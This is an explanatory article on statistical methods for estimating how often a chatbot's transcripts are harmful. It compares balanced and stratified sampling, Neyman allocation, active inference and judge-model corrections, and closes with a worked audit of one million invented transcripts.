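Survey statisticians would normally use û only to set the inclusion probabilities. Tillé and Wilhelm recommend balancing on the variables that predict the outcome, which in an audit would be the prompt categories and the risk score. If the model predicts too much harm in health questions and too little in coding, balancing on the categories removes both errors, but balancing on û might not.

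### Interval widths in the experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic and eight real datasets. They ran 10,000 repetitions, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows average interval widths when the budget covered 10% of the labels. The last three methods use predictions in the estimate.

| Dataset | Simple random sample | Equal probabilities | Independent draws by uncertainty | Balanced draw | Reduction from balancing |
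|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 0.3171 | 0.1690 | 0.1443 | 0.0722 | 50% |
| Nonlinear (synthetic) | 0.7786 | 0.3626 | 0.2963 | 0.1370 | 54% |
| Life | 3.0828 | 1.4509 | 1.3050 | 0.7265 | 44% |
| Concrete | 7.1217 | 3.9367 | 3.7415 | 2.6406 | 29% |
| Superconductor | 3.2664 | 1.6711 | 1.5950 | 1.1680 | 27% |
| Communities | 0.0722 | 0.0516 | 0.0509 | 0.0466 | 8% |
| Post-election survey | 0.0571 | 0.0426 | 0.0403 | 0.0381 | 5% |

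Halving an interval's width normally takes four times as many labels, so the gains at the top of the table are very large. The 5% gain at the bottom is equivalent to about 12% more labels. The post-election survey is the only dataset in the table with a yes-or-no outcome, although Communities, which has a numeric outcome, gained only slightly more.

The narrower intervals seem to reflect better estimates. On a dataset of 17,000 hourly bike rentals, the balanced draw's root-mean-square error was 30–50% lower than the alternatives', and its intervals covered the truth about 90% of the time. So the prediction errors in some of these datasets must have been related to û, or to something else the draw controlled, possibly because models often underpredict unusually high values. If those values also have the largest errors, û does carry information about the error's sign. Some of the gain may also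 come from a steadier sample size. None of the three comparison methods was a fixed-size draw with the same unequal probabilities, which would have separated the two effects.

The credit-card fraud dataset is the closest to an audit. It has 492 frauds among about 284,000 transactions, a rate of 0.17%, which is close to OpenAI's figure for weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The balanced draw had the lowest error and the narrowest intervals of the four methods. Its coverage was also accurate, which is encouraging because intervals based on the normal distribution often fail for rare events. But the budgets ran from roughly 20,000 to 60,000 labels. Even at the smallest budget, a simple random sample would contain about 35 frauds, whereas a sample of 3,000 would contain about five. The true label of every transaction was also available for training the two models,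 whereas an auditor would have to pay for training labels or take them from earlier audits.

### Why yes-or-no labels gain little

A yes-or-no label stays unpredictable even when its probability is known exactly. If a transcript has a probability p of being harmful and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(y-q)^2\bigr]=p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$$

Balancing can remove only the last part. If p is 1% and the model predicts 2%, that part makes up 1% of the total. If the model predicts 10%, that part makes up 45%, but anyone who compared the predictions with a few hundred labels would probably notice and correct an error that large.

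For most measurements on a continuous scale, by contrast, a good set of features can leave very little unexplained. Most of what remains may then be the systematic error of an imperfect model, so balancing can remove much more. This probably explains much of the difference between the synthetic data and the survey.

The earlier example with 5 million transcripts, 5,000 of them harmful, shows how small the gain could be in an audit. A good risk model gave high scores to 100,000 transcripts, of which 4,750 were harmful. With 3,000 labels, using each score group's true harm rate as a prediction in the estimate would cut the variance of a simple random sample by about 4%, while sampling in proportion to the score would cut it by 86%. Also balancing the proportional sample on the two groups' harm rates would reduce the variance by only another 1.3%.

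The sign problem doesn't arise in this last step because a model that predicts "harmless" for every transcript can err only by missing harm. Its errors therefore all have the same sign, and the risk score predicts them well. The gain is still small because, as with prompt categories, most of the uncertainty lies within the groups. An auditor who used the groups' harm rates as predictions in the difference estimator would remove the same 1.3%, and also balancing on those rates would give no further gain.

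In the post-election survey, most of the gain came from the predictions. Using them with equal inclusion probabilities narrowed the interval as much as collecting 1.8 times as many labels would have. Sampling by uncertainty added the equivalent of about 12% more labels, and so did balancing the sample. But for a rare harm, nearly all of the gain comes from the inclusion probabilities.

### When the uncertainty estimates are wrong

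The inclusion probabilities are only as good as the uncertainty estimates used to set them. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, returned to the post-election survey with a predictor trained on a small dataset. Sampling according to the predictor's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling, and the precision varied much more between trials. This happened because the predictor was wrong about the answers of a few people with very low inclusion probabilities.

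Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, used Zrnic and Candès's code and found a milder version of the problem. They ran the version that processes the survey one person at a time and updates the model as it goes. Uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the usual half-and-half mix, and the pattern was similar on two other real datasets and a synthetic one. Zrnic and Candès had reported savings of 30–35% over uniform sampling in this setting, but their uniform baseline used a model that was never updated with the new labels. Much of that saving may have come from better predictions rather than better sampling.

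Mixing with a uniform rate limits how much the variance can grow. At τ = 0.5, every transcript keeps at least half of its uniform probability, so no weight is more than twice the uniform weight. The variance is then at most about twice that of uniform sampling with the same predictions, so the interval is at most about 41% wider. The table shows the effect of mixing in the earlier example, where a simple random sample of 3,000 has a 95% margin of ±0.113 points.

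| Risk score | Harmful transcripts with a high score | Margin, score only | Margin, half score and half uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4,750 of 5,000 | ±0.042 | ±0.042 |
| Mediocre | 3,000 of 5,000 | ±0.102 | ±0.086 |
| Useless | 100 of 5,000 | ±0.158 | ±0.129 |

The mix does almost no harm when the score is good, and it helps when the score is mediocre or useless, though with a useless score it is still worse than uniform sampling.

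Li and colleagues choose the mix from the data instead of fixing it at one half. They define a path of sampling rules that all use the same expected number of labels, from the uncertainty-based rule at ρ = 0 to the uniform rule at ρ = 1. Their recommended path is geometric:

$$\pi_k^{(\rho)}\ \propto\ \pi_k^{\,1-\rho}\,\Bigl(\frac nN\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

They estimate the expected squared error ê_k² for each item and pick the ρ that minimises Σ ê_k²/π_k^{(ρ)}, the part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule. If the estimated ρ converges to the best ρ, the large-sample variance is no higher than at either end of the path.

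The weak point is ê, which may be wrong in the same places as the original uncertainty. If the auditor set the original inclusion probabilities in proportion to ê, this procedure would always choose ρ = 0 and offer no protection. Li and colleagues therefore allow for the worst set of mistakes in the ê_k² up to a total size c, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The worst mistakes fall on the items with the lowest inclusion probabilities, and the problem becomes

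$$\min_{\rho}\ \left[\ \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\hat e_k^{\,2}}{\pi_k^{(\rho)}}+c\,\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\bigl(\pi_k^{(\rho)}\bigr)^2}}\ \right]$$

The second term penalises small inclusion probabilities, so a larger c moves the design towards uniform sampling. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out parts of the labelled data.

In the survey experiments, part of the budget went to an initial set of labels used to estimate ê. When this set was small, sampling by uncertainty did much worse than uniform sampling, while the robust method stayed close to uniform. As the set grew, the robust method relied more on the uncertainty estimates. It did at least as well as both alternatives at every size tested.

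They also tested the method on text labelling, using confidence scores that GPT-4o reported for its own answers. Two of the tasks resemble an audit because they estimate the share of news articles with a right-wing slant and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Sampling in proportion to the reported uncertainty often gave wide intervals, because GPT-4o reported high confidence in many wrong answers. The robust method was essentially never worse than uniform sampling, and in some cases it beat both alternatives by a large margin. An auditor who asks a judge model for confidence scores should expect the same overconfidence.

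Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of the allowed mistakes can leave the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. The choice would be especially hard for a rare harm. If the harm rate is 0.1%, about 60% of initial random samples of 500 transcripts contain no harmful ones, and in those cases cross-validation has no examples of missed harm to use. Unless labels from earlier audits are available, a fixed uniform share such as one half is probably safer.

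## Two experiments of 2026: what is left to gain after stratifying

Balanced Active Inference beat three other designs, none of which stratified the sample by the model's predictions. Stratifying is much simpler than the cube method and may provide most of the benefit of using predictions. Two groups of researchers tested this in October 2026 on model outputs whose labels were all known. They simulated thousands of audits, revealing only the labels that each audit would have bought, and compared the estimates with the truth. Neither group used the cube method, but their results are still relevant to balancing because stratified sampling is a special case of balanced sampling.

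*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used four datasets. Three of them contain 648 to 2,870 pairs of responses each and record which response people preferred. Two judge models predicted each preference. The fourth contains the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. Human raters decided whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic score predicted their verdict. The simulated auditor could label a quarter of each dataset, which in the fourth meant 250 answers per system.

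Changing one thing at a time separated the possible gains. Applying different estimators to the same labels showed what correcting the estimate adds, and changing the number of labels in each stratum while keeping the same estimator showed what allocation adds. Both comparisons started from a sample stratified into ten score bins of equal size, with labels in proportion to bin size and no correction. Compared with using no bins, this stratification cut the mean squared error by 7 to 38% on the preference data and by as much as 66% for one question-answering system. The gain disappeared when the scores were shuffled at random.

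### Correcting the estimate after stratifying

The correction uses the scores a second time, after people have labelled the sample:

$$\hat p_b=\sum_h W_h\,\bigl\{\bar y_h+b_h\,(\bar s_{h,\text{all}}-\bar s_h)\bigr\}$$

Here ȳ_h and s̄_h are the average label and average score of the sampled items in bin h, and s̄_{h,all} is the average score of all items in the bin. If the sampled items have a higher average score than the whole bin, a positive b_h lowers the estimate. Setting b_h to 0 gives the plain stratified estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator of prediction-powered inference. Fitting b_h to the labels amounts to calibrating on the score within each bin.

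The best possible b_h cuts a bin's variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between score and label inside the bin. That correlation is usually weak, because items in a narrow bin have similar scores. Using the full set of labels, Liu, Zou and colleagues calculated the best value for every bin and found that these values would reduce the mean squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27%. An auditor has to estimate b_h from the sample, which adds noise. On the preference data, fitting a separate value in each bin made the error 3 to 9% larger than with no correction.

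The table shows how a fitted correction changes the mean squared error for the preference data, depending on how finely the sample was already stratified.

| Score bins in each group of items | Straight-line correction | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no stratification by score) | 5.5% to 38% lower | 5.6% to 38% lower |
| 5 | 0% to 2.1% lower | 1.7% lower to 0.5% higher |
| 10 | 0.8% lower to 0.5% higher | 0.6% lower to 0.3% higher |

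The correction alone achieved almost exactly the same gain as stratifying into ten bins alone, and combining the two added less than 1%. This fits the theory of balancing and calibration. An auditor who balances a sample on the risk score should expect little further gain from calibrating on the same score. Using different variables at the two stages can add something, but only if each predicts harm that the other does not.

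At first sight, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*. They estimated the average quality of about 26,000 school essays by combining ChatGPT's grades with human grades for 30% of them. Although their estimator already corrected for ChatGPT's errors, stratifying by ChatGPT's grade and the essay's length reduced the variance by a further 21% or so. The gain was similar in a second set of 5,294 essays.

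But they had fixed b at 1, which was a poor choice for these grades. In the second set, among pupils in the control group, ChatGPT graded the weakest quarter of essays about half a point too high and the strongest quarter about 1.75 points too high, so an extra point from ChatGPT corresponded to only about half a point from a human grader. A fitted b of roughly one half would have removed most of this pattern, and stratifying would then have gained less. The two methods remove the same error only when the correction fits well. Stratifying is safer because it needs no fitted slope.

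### How many labels each bin should get

Allocation made more difference in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, where Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.5 answered correctly on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The true figure was 80.54%. The model also gave a probability that each answer was right, and they sorted the answers by that probability into at most five bins. They simulated 5,000 audits for each way of dividing 200 labels among the bins. The error for simple random sampling in the table comes from the standard formula.

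| Allocation of 200 labels | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|
| Equal number in each bin | 4.56 |
| Simple random sample, no bins | 2.76 |
| In proportion to bin size | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true standard deviations | 2.41 |

Equal allocation was much worse than not stratifying. Most model answers come with high stated confidence, so one or two bins contain nearly all of them. If five bins share 200 labels equally and one bin holds 90% of the answers, that bin gets only 40 labels but has 90% of the weight in the estimate. An auditor who gave every prompt category the same number of labels could make the same mistake, especially if much of the harm were in the largest categories.

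The confidence figures only determined the bins, so they did not have to be accurate. On a second benchmark that included images, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points.

Neyman allocation reduced the variance by only 4% compared with proportional allocation, and Mozer and colleagues found a gain of 3 to 4% even when they used the true standard deviations. The gains were small because the strata had similar standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.4 at 80% and 0.3 at 90%, so the ideal allocation stays close to proportional. In the earlier example of a rare harm with one sensitive category, the standard deviations differed by a factor of nine, so Neyman allocation helped far more. Mozer and colleagues' advice to use proportional allocation by default therefore does not apply to an audit of rare harms.

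Even for common outcomes, allocation can help if some bins contain almost no variation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer each benchmark question ten times. They binned the questions by how much the answers varied in meaning, with a separate bin for questions whose ten answers all matched, and gave more labels to the bins with more varied answers. On 3,000 questions, averaged over five labeling budgets, the mean squared error was 91.4% of that of simple random sampling under proportional allocation, 83.7% under their rule and 82.8% under true Neyman allocation. At 100 labels, their rule appeared to beat true Neyman allocation, the theoretical optimum, by five points, so differences of a few points at any one budget may be noise.

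Their rule was also cautious. It added 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. A yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no bin could be sampled more than 1.67 times as heavily as another.

Liu, Zou and colleagues allocated labels without such caution. They predicted the variation in each bin from the scores alone, treating a score of s as a probability, so that a bin with an average score of s̄ has a predicted variance of s̄(1 − s̄). This allocation lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The system with the largest reduction, RTR-2, had no variation in its five lowest-scoring bins, so moving labels out of them added no error. The system with the largest increase, Post + rerank, had scores close to 1 in its top bin. The rule therefore predicted little variation there and cut the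 bin's labels from 25 to 5. But the evidence supported only 77% of the answers in that bin, and the variance from it rose more than sixfold.

An overconfident risk score would do the same damage in an audit by taking labels away from transcripts that look harmless. A mixture limits the damage, as it did for unequal sampling of single items. When Liu, Zou and colleagues allocated a fifth of the labels in proportion to bin size and the rest by predicted variance, the error fell for 17 systems instead of 13, and the increase in error for Post + rerank shrank from 72% to 25%.

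Allocation by predicted variance lowered the error for most systems, but it identified the best of the 19 in 97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. The best system happened to be one of the two whose estimates the rule worsened most. An auditor who wants to know which of two model versions is more harmful should therefore check the error of the difference between them as well as the error of each rate.

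### Learning the allocation from a pilot

An auditor can label a pilot sample to find the bins that vary most, instead of relying on the scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues used 50 of the 250 labels per system for the pilot, then allocated the other 200 according to the spread of the prediction errors in each bin.

Averaging the pilot labels with the later ones can bias a bin's estimated harm rate downward. Suppose the true rate is 10%. The auditor labels five transcripts in the pilot, then five more if none of those is harmful, or 20 more if any is. The average of all the labels will be 8.2% in expectation, because pilots with no harmful transcripts get more weight than the others. They happen 59% of the time and make up half of the final sample, while pilots with at least one harmful transcript make up only a fifth.

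One unbiased alternative lets the pilot labels count only for themselves and uses the later labels to represent the rest of the bin:

$$\hat p_h=\frac{m_h\,\bar y_{h,\text{pilot}}+(N_h-m_h)\,\bar y_{h,\text{later}}}{N_h}$$

Here m_h is the number of pilot labels. Choi and colleagues recommend this estimator for two-stage audits, but in a large log, where m_h is tiny compared with N_h, the pilot labels contribute almost nothing to the estimate. If the pilot takes a fifth of the budget and the final allocation is proportional, the variance rises by 25%. Another option is to keep both sets of labels but fix their relative weights before the pilot, so that the results cannot influence the weights.

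Whether the pilot appeared to help depended on the estimator. With the allocation learned from the pilot, simple averaging beat the proportional stratified estimate for 14 of the 19 systems, but with a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. The estimator with fixed weights beat the proportional stratified estimate for one system, and the estimator in the formula beat it for none.

The learned allocation also did worse than the mixture that used only the scores, for all 19 systems. Five pilot labels per bin are too few to measure how much the labels in a bin vary. Averaging the learned and score-based allocations worked better. With simple averaging of the labels, the combined allocation beat the score-based mixture for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction in mean squared error of 7%. But it did better in only one of the eight comparisons on the preference data.

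The more accurate estimates came with unreliable margins of error. For this averaged allocation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88.09 to 93.54% of simulations, depending on the system, compared with 93.75 to 95.08% for the score-based mixture. Liu, Zou and colleagues traced the causes using the purely learned allocation, where coverage was as low as 75%. Replacing each estimated variance with the correct one raised coverage to 87 to 95%, and also removing the bias raised it to about 95% for every system.

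Even without bias, the typical interval was too narrow. With the fixed-weight estimator, the variance estimates were correct on average to within 1%, but only because a few very large estimates offset many small ones. The median estimate was 25 to 45% too low.

A pilot would be even less useful for rare harms. At a harm rate of 0.1%, about 95% of pilots with 50 labels contain no harmful transcripts. Choi and colleagues add a small constant to each bin's count so that its estimated variation is never zero. But if every bin has the same number of pilot labels and none of them are harmful, every bin gets the same estimate, and the allocation becomes roughly proportional. Labels from an earlier audit are a better guide, and they don't cause this bias if the auditor leaves them out of the new estimate.

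Choi and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, to derive a margin of error that is valid for any fixed allocation, however rare the harm. With proportional allocation, using it to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million labels. Auditors with a few thousand labels therefore have to use approximate intervals, and should test them by simulation on data with known labels.

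### Selecting single items

The ten-bin sample is also hard to beat with active statistical inference, which selects items one at a time. The robust version, which shifts towards uniform sampling when the uncertainty estimates look unreliable, beat its own uniform baseline for 18 of the 19 systems in Liu, Zou and colleagues' tests, but beat the proportional stratified estimate for only four. The original method, with a cap on the number of labels, beat that estimate for seven. On the preference data, the robust version lost all eight comparisons. It also exceeded its budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs on the question-answering systems, because it selects each item independently.

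Liu, Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with another method that weights items individually, which did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the small model was confident about a question that the larger one got wrong, the question had a low chance of selection and therefore a very large weight. In a stratified sample, all the items in a bin have the same weight, so one surprising label distorts the estimate less.

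These results suggest that much of the published gain from active inference comes from using the predictions at all, which stratification also does. But the outcomes were common, and the samples covered a quarter of each dataset. For rare harms, sampling in proportion to the risk score can still be far better than a stratified sample with proportional allocation. A fairer comparison in that case would use a stratified sample with Neyman allocation across the score bins.

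### When a judge model saves human labels

Instead of labelling outputs directly, people can measure a judge model's error rates, and the auditor can then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to its verdicts on the whole log. Choi and colleagues calculated when this takes fewer human labels than a simple random sample. If p is the true rate, r the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the ratio of the labels needed for direct auditing to the labels needed for checking the judge is

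$$\eta=\frac{p(1-p)\,(r-f)^2}{\Bigl[p\sqrt{r(1-r)}+(1-p)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\Bigr]^2}$$

A judge saves labels if η is above 1. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven. η was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on the benchmark with images.

Most of the judges had high accuracy, but an accurate judge can still be of little use in an audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet η was 0.25, so checking the judge would take four times as many human labels as auditing the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have been 80.5% accurate. A judge's usefulness depends on the gap between r and f. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with an accuracy of 89% and an η of 1.45.

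Even these results overstate the benefit of using a judge. The formula assumes unlimited verdicts from the judge and a free supply of examples known to be right or wrong. It also compares the judge with a simple random sample, although a sample stratified by confidence would have been harder to beat. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of the judge's verdicts, the best pair saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the other five pairs, the break-even price ranged from $0.34 to $21.55.

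The formula also shows how low the false-positive rate must be for a rare harm. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless transcripts has an η of 0.16, so checking the judge would take about six times as many labels as auditing directly. The two methods need the same number of labels at a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, and at 0.01% checking the judge takes less than a seventh as many as auditing directly. The calculation leaves out the work of finding harmful transcripts to measure the sensitivity, which is considerable when only one in a thousand is harmful.

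An auditor may also have several judges with different prices. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which models to consult for each item and then deciding whether to buy a human label. This can produce narrower intervals than relying on one model, though the gain varies with the models' prices and errors. The method's budget excludes the labels used to calibrate it, so an auditor without suitable labels from an earlier audit would have to pay for those as well.

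## A worked audit: 2,000 labels for one million transcripts

In this invented audit, a chatbot's log contains one million transcripts from four weeks, and the auditor can pay people to label 2,000 of them. The traffic shares and harm rates below are also made up. A real auditor would know the shares but not the rates. The log is about the size of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so a researcher could try the whole procedure on real text. WildChat has 1,039,785 transcripts, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

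| Category | Share of traffic | True harm rate | Harmful transcripts in the log | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 600 | 298 |
| Writing | 30% | 0.2% | 600 | 600 | 422 |
| Information | 25% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 500 | 497 |
| Health and emotional support | 10% | 2% | 2,000 | 200 | 440 |
| Role-play | 5% | 5% | 2,500 | 100 | 343 |
| Total | 100% | 0.64% | 6,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

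The formulas for stratified samples give these errors:

| Design | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Variance, compared with a simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.178 | ±0.350 | |
| Proportional allocation | 0.176 | ±0.346 | 2% lower |
| Half proportional, half Neyman | 0.148 | ±0.291 | 31% lower |
| Neyman allocation | 0.142 | ±0.279 | 36% lower |

A simple random sample would need about 3,150 labels to match the precision of the Neyman design. Even so, the Neyman design's margin of error is more than 40% of the rate.

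The mix of transcripts in the Neyman sample differs greatly from the mix in the log. Role-play makes up 5% of the traffic but 17% of the labels. On average, 29 of the 2,000 labelled transcripts (1.45%) are harmful, so an auditor who reported that share without weights would report more than twice the true rate. With weights, each sampled role-play transcript represents 146 transcripts in the log, each coding transcript represents 1,007, and the estimate averages 0.64%.

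### Why matching the category totals gains so little

Proportional allocation makes the sample match all five category totals, as balancing or calibration on the categories would. The variance falls by the share of the variation in the labels that lies between categories:

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2}{p\,(1-p)}$$

If every harm rate fell to a tenth of its value, the differences between the rates would also fall to a tenth, and their squares to a hundredth, but the denominator would fall only to about a tenth. The gain from matching the totals therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the harm rate. The table repeats the calculation with all five rates multiplied or divided by ten.

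| Overall harm rate | Variance reduction from matching category totals | Variance reduction from Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 22% | 42% |
| 0.64% | 2% | 36% |
| 0.064% | 0.2% | 36% |

Neyman allocation keeps its advantage when harm is rare because that advantage depends on the ratios between the rates, not their differences. At low rates, the standard deviation in a category is close to √p_h, and the variance relative to a simple random sample is about (Σ W_h √p_h)²/p. Dividing every rate by ten leaves this relative variance unchanged. Role-play transcripts are harmful 50 times as often as coding transcripts, so they should be about seven times as likely to be sampled, however rare harm is overall.

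### Adding a risk flag

Suppose a cheap model flags 2% of the transcripts, and these 20,000 include 60% of the harmful ones. Then 19.2% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, compared with 0.26% of the rest. The flag predicts harm much better than the categories do, so matching the flag's total is more useful than matching theirs. If exactly 40 of the 2,000 sampled transcripts are flagged, the same 2% share as in the traffic, the estimated harm rate has 11% less variance than it would with a simple random sample.

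Oversampling the flagged transcripts reduces the variance much more. Neyman allocation gives them 272 labels instead of 40, which cuts the variance by 47% relative to a simple random sample and lowers the standard error to 0.129 points. The auditor can also allocate by both flag and category. If the flag catches 60% of the harm in every category, and 19.2% of the transcripts it flags in each are harmful, the variance is 65% lower than in a simple random sample and the standard error is 0.106 points. The sample then contains about 75 harmful transcripts on average, compared with 13 in a simple random sample.

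These gains are plausible for a real classifier. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube samples videos at rates based on a classifier's score and then post-stratifies by that score. Together, the two steps more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%, so they at least halved the variance.

### Many totals, few labels

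The cube method becomes useful when the auditor wants to match many totals at once, though it is not needed for five categories. Suppose the auditor splits the five categories into 12 narrower ones and also wants the right mix of 20 languages, three products (the website, the phone app and the programming interface) and four weeks. That makes 12 × 20 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 cells. With 2,000 labels, at least 880 cells would be empty, and weighting could not fill them afterwards. A stratified design with two labels per cell, the minimum for estimating the variation within each, would need 5,760 labels.

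The separate totals for category, language, product and week require far fewer conditions. Each set of totals adds up to the same one million transcripts, so the last total in a set follows from the others. That leaves 1 + 11 + 19 + 2 + 3 = 36 independent conditions, which the cube method can handle.

*Revisiting Randomization with the Cube Method* (Davezies, Hollard and Vergara Merino, 2024) compared the two approaches in simulated randomised trials, where the aim is to divide 500 units into similar treatment and control groups. The number of characteristics ranged from one to 30. Stratifying on every combination helped when there were few characteristics. With more, it left the groups less alike than a plain random split, because the strata became so small that assignment within them was close to a coin toss. The cube method kept the groups much more alike, and it lost no precision when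 29 of the 30 characteristics were unrelated to the outcome.

A trial puts half its units in each group, but this audit selects one transcript in 500, so the results may not transfer exactly. The theory also requires the number of characteristics to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of units. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, which suggests that an auditor with 36 conditions shouldn't add many more.

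Balancing on the extra totals hardly improves the estimate of the overall harm rate. If English transcripts made up 60% of the traffic and the harm rate were twice as high in other languages, balancing on English would reduce the estimate's variance by less than 0.1%. Three other benefits justify the effort of balancing on these totals.

A balanced draw prevents unequal sampling from distorting the rest of the sample. The Neyman design gives coding and writing few labels with large weights, so its estimates of quantities unrelated to harm are less precise. Without balancing, the weighted share of English transcripts would have a 95% margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.1 in a simple random sample. Balancing on language removes most of this error.

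Calibrating an unbalanced sample to match 36 totals would add roughly 2% to the variance, which would cancel the 2% reduction from the category totals. After a balanced draw, the weights barely need to change, so calibration adds almost no variance.

The most useful benefit of balancing is control over how many labels each group gets. A language with 1% of the traffic would get 20 labels on average in a simple random sample, but the number would range from about 12 to 29. A balanced sample with equal probabilities would contain close to 20 every time. This suits the EU rules, under which auditors are to consider the whole period and relevant partitions of the data. But 20 labels are far too few to estimate a separate harm rate for that language, so an auditor who needs one has to raise the inclusion probabilities of that language's transcripts.

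### The procedure, in order

1. Fix the list and the definitions. The auditor obtains the log for the four weeks, records what it leaves out, and runs one fixed version of the category classifier and the risk model on every transcript. The written definition of harm must also state how much of the user's history the labellers will see. This choice can matter more than any sampling method. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had a judge model rate health conversations that users in four countries had donated. Adding what the user had revealed in earlier conversations raised the share with high-risk responses by 13 to 17 percentage points.

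2. Set the inclusion probabilities. These come from the risk scores and from earlier labels, and neither is safe to use directly. Liu warns that classifiers often learn from data with extra positive examples, so their scores are not true probabilities until someone adjusts them using past labels. Past labels can mislead too, if there are few of them. An audit with 298 coding labels has a 74% chance of finding no harm in coding, and Neyman's rule would then give coding no labels the next time. Mixing the Neyman allocation half and half with the proportional one avoids this. It costs little, as the second table shows, and it lowers the largest weight from 1,007 to 668.

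3. Draw the sample. In R, the function *samplecube* needs only a table of the balancing variables and a list of the inclusion probabilities, and it shuffles the transcripts by default. With 36 conditions, the auditor should choose the landing option that drops balancing variables one at a time. The auditor should also publish the random seed, or have an outsider choose it. A company that could redraw the sample until it liked the result would make the weights worthless.

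4. Label the transcripts. Labellers should see them in random order, without the flag or the weight. If a judge model does the labelling, people need to check a random part of its verdicts, as they do at Pinterest. Some transcripts will have no verdict when the auditor calculates the result. Liu points out that harmful items may take longer to review, in which case an early estimate will be too low and no weighting can correct it.

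5. Calibrate the weights by raking them to the same 36 totals and to the number of flagged transcripts. This corrects what the landing phase left unbalanced and may compensate for some missing verdicts.

6. Estimate the variance from the residuals, with the formula for balanced samples. Dividing by n − m instead of n, with 37 conditions, increases the estimated variance by about 2%.

7. Report the weighted rate and its interval, along with the number of labels and harmful transcripts in each category, the inclusion probabilities, the totals used and the judge's error rates. A reader can then recalculate the result and see how much of it depends on one or two transcripts.

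Economists have studied the second step in detail because experimenters often use a small pilot to decide how many people to assign to each group. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) showed that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than groups of equal size, especially when the outcome is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values account for most of its variation, as with rare yes-or-no labels.

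Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, ran simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30 people, the average loss from Neyman allocation was infinite in six of nine settings, because some pilots showed no variation in one group and Neyman allocation then assigned no one to that group in the main experiment. Yamin's alternative for two groups replaces each estimated standard deviation with the middle of its confidence interval. If 298 coding labels include no harm, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. The middle is 0.05, which is closer than zero to the true value of 0.032.

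In the third step, the balancing variables must also fix the number of labels. The category variables are enough if the inclusion probabilities depend only on the prompt category. If the probabilities also depend on the flag, the auditor should add the inclusion probability as a balancing variable. Together with the flag, this makes 38 conditions.

The cube method may not give the best possible balance. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (2026) presents a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies candidate designs and selects among them, and reports that it can balance samples substantially better than the cube method. The improvement would hardly matter for this audit, because even perfect balance on these totals adds little to the precision of the harm rate.

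### An interval from 29 harmful transcripts

Suppose the Neyman sample contains no harmful transcripts in coding, one in writing, two in information, nine in health and 17 in role-play. This is a typical result. The estimated number in the log is

$$1\times 711+2\times 503+9\times 227+17\times 146\approx 6{,}240,$$

or 0.62%. The standard formula gives a 95% interval from 0.36% to 0.89%. But a single harmful coding transcript would have raised the estimate by 0.10 points, and the formula treats the risk of missing one as zero.

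Under Neyman allocation, each category's share of the true variance equals its share of the labels. Coding's share is 15%, and the estimated variance omits that part if the sample contains no harmful coding transcript. In about 87% of samples, at least one of the three safest categories has no harmful transcripts. In Liu's simulation of a similar problem with 1,000 labels, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small when the sample contained no violations from the low-risk group. In another simulation, modelled on YouTube's data, the usual intervals performed poorly with fewer than about 100,000 labels.

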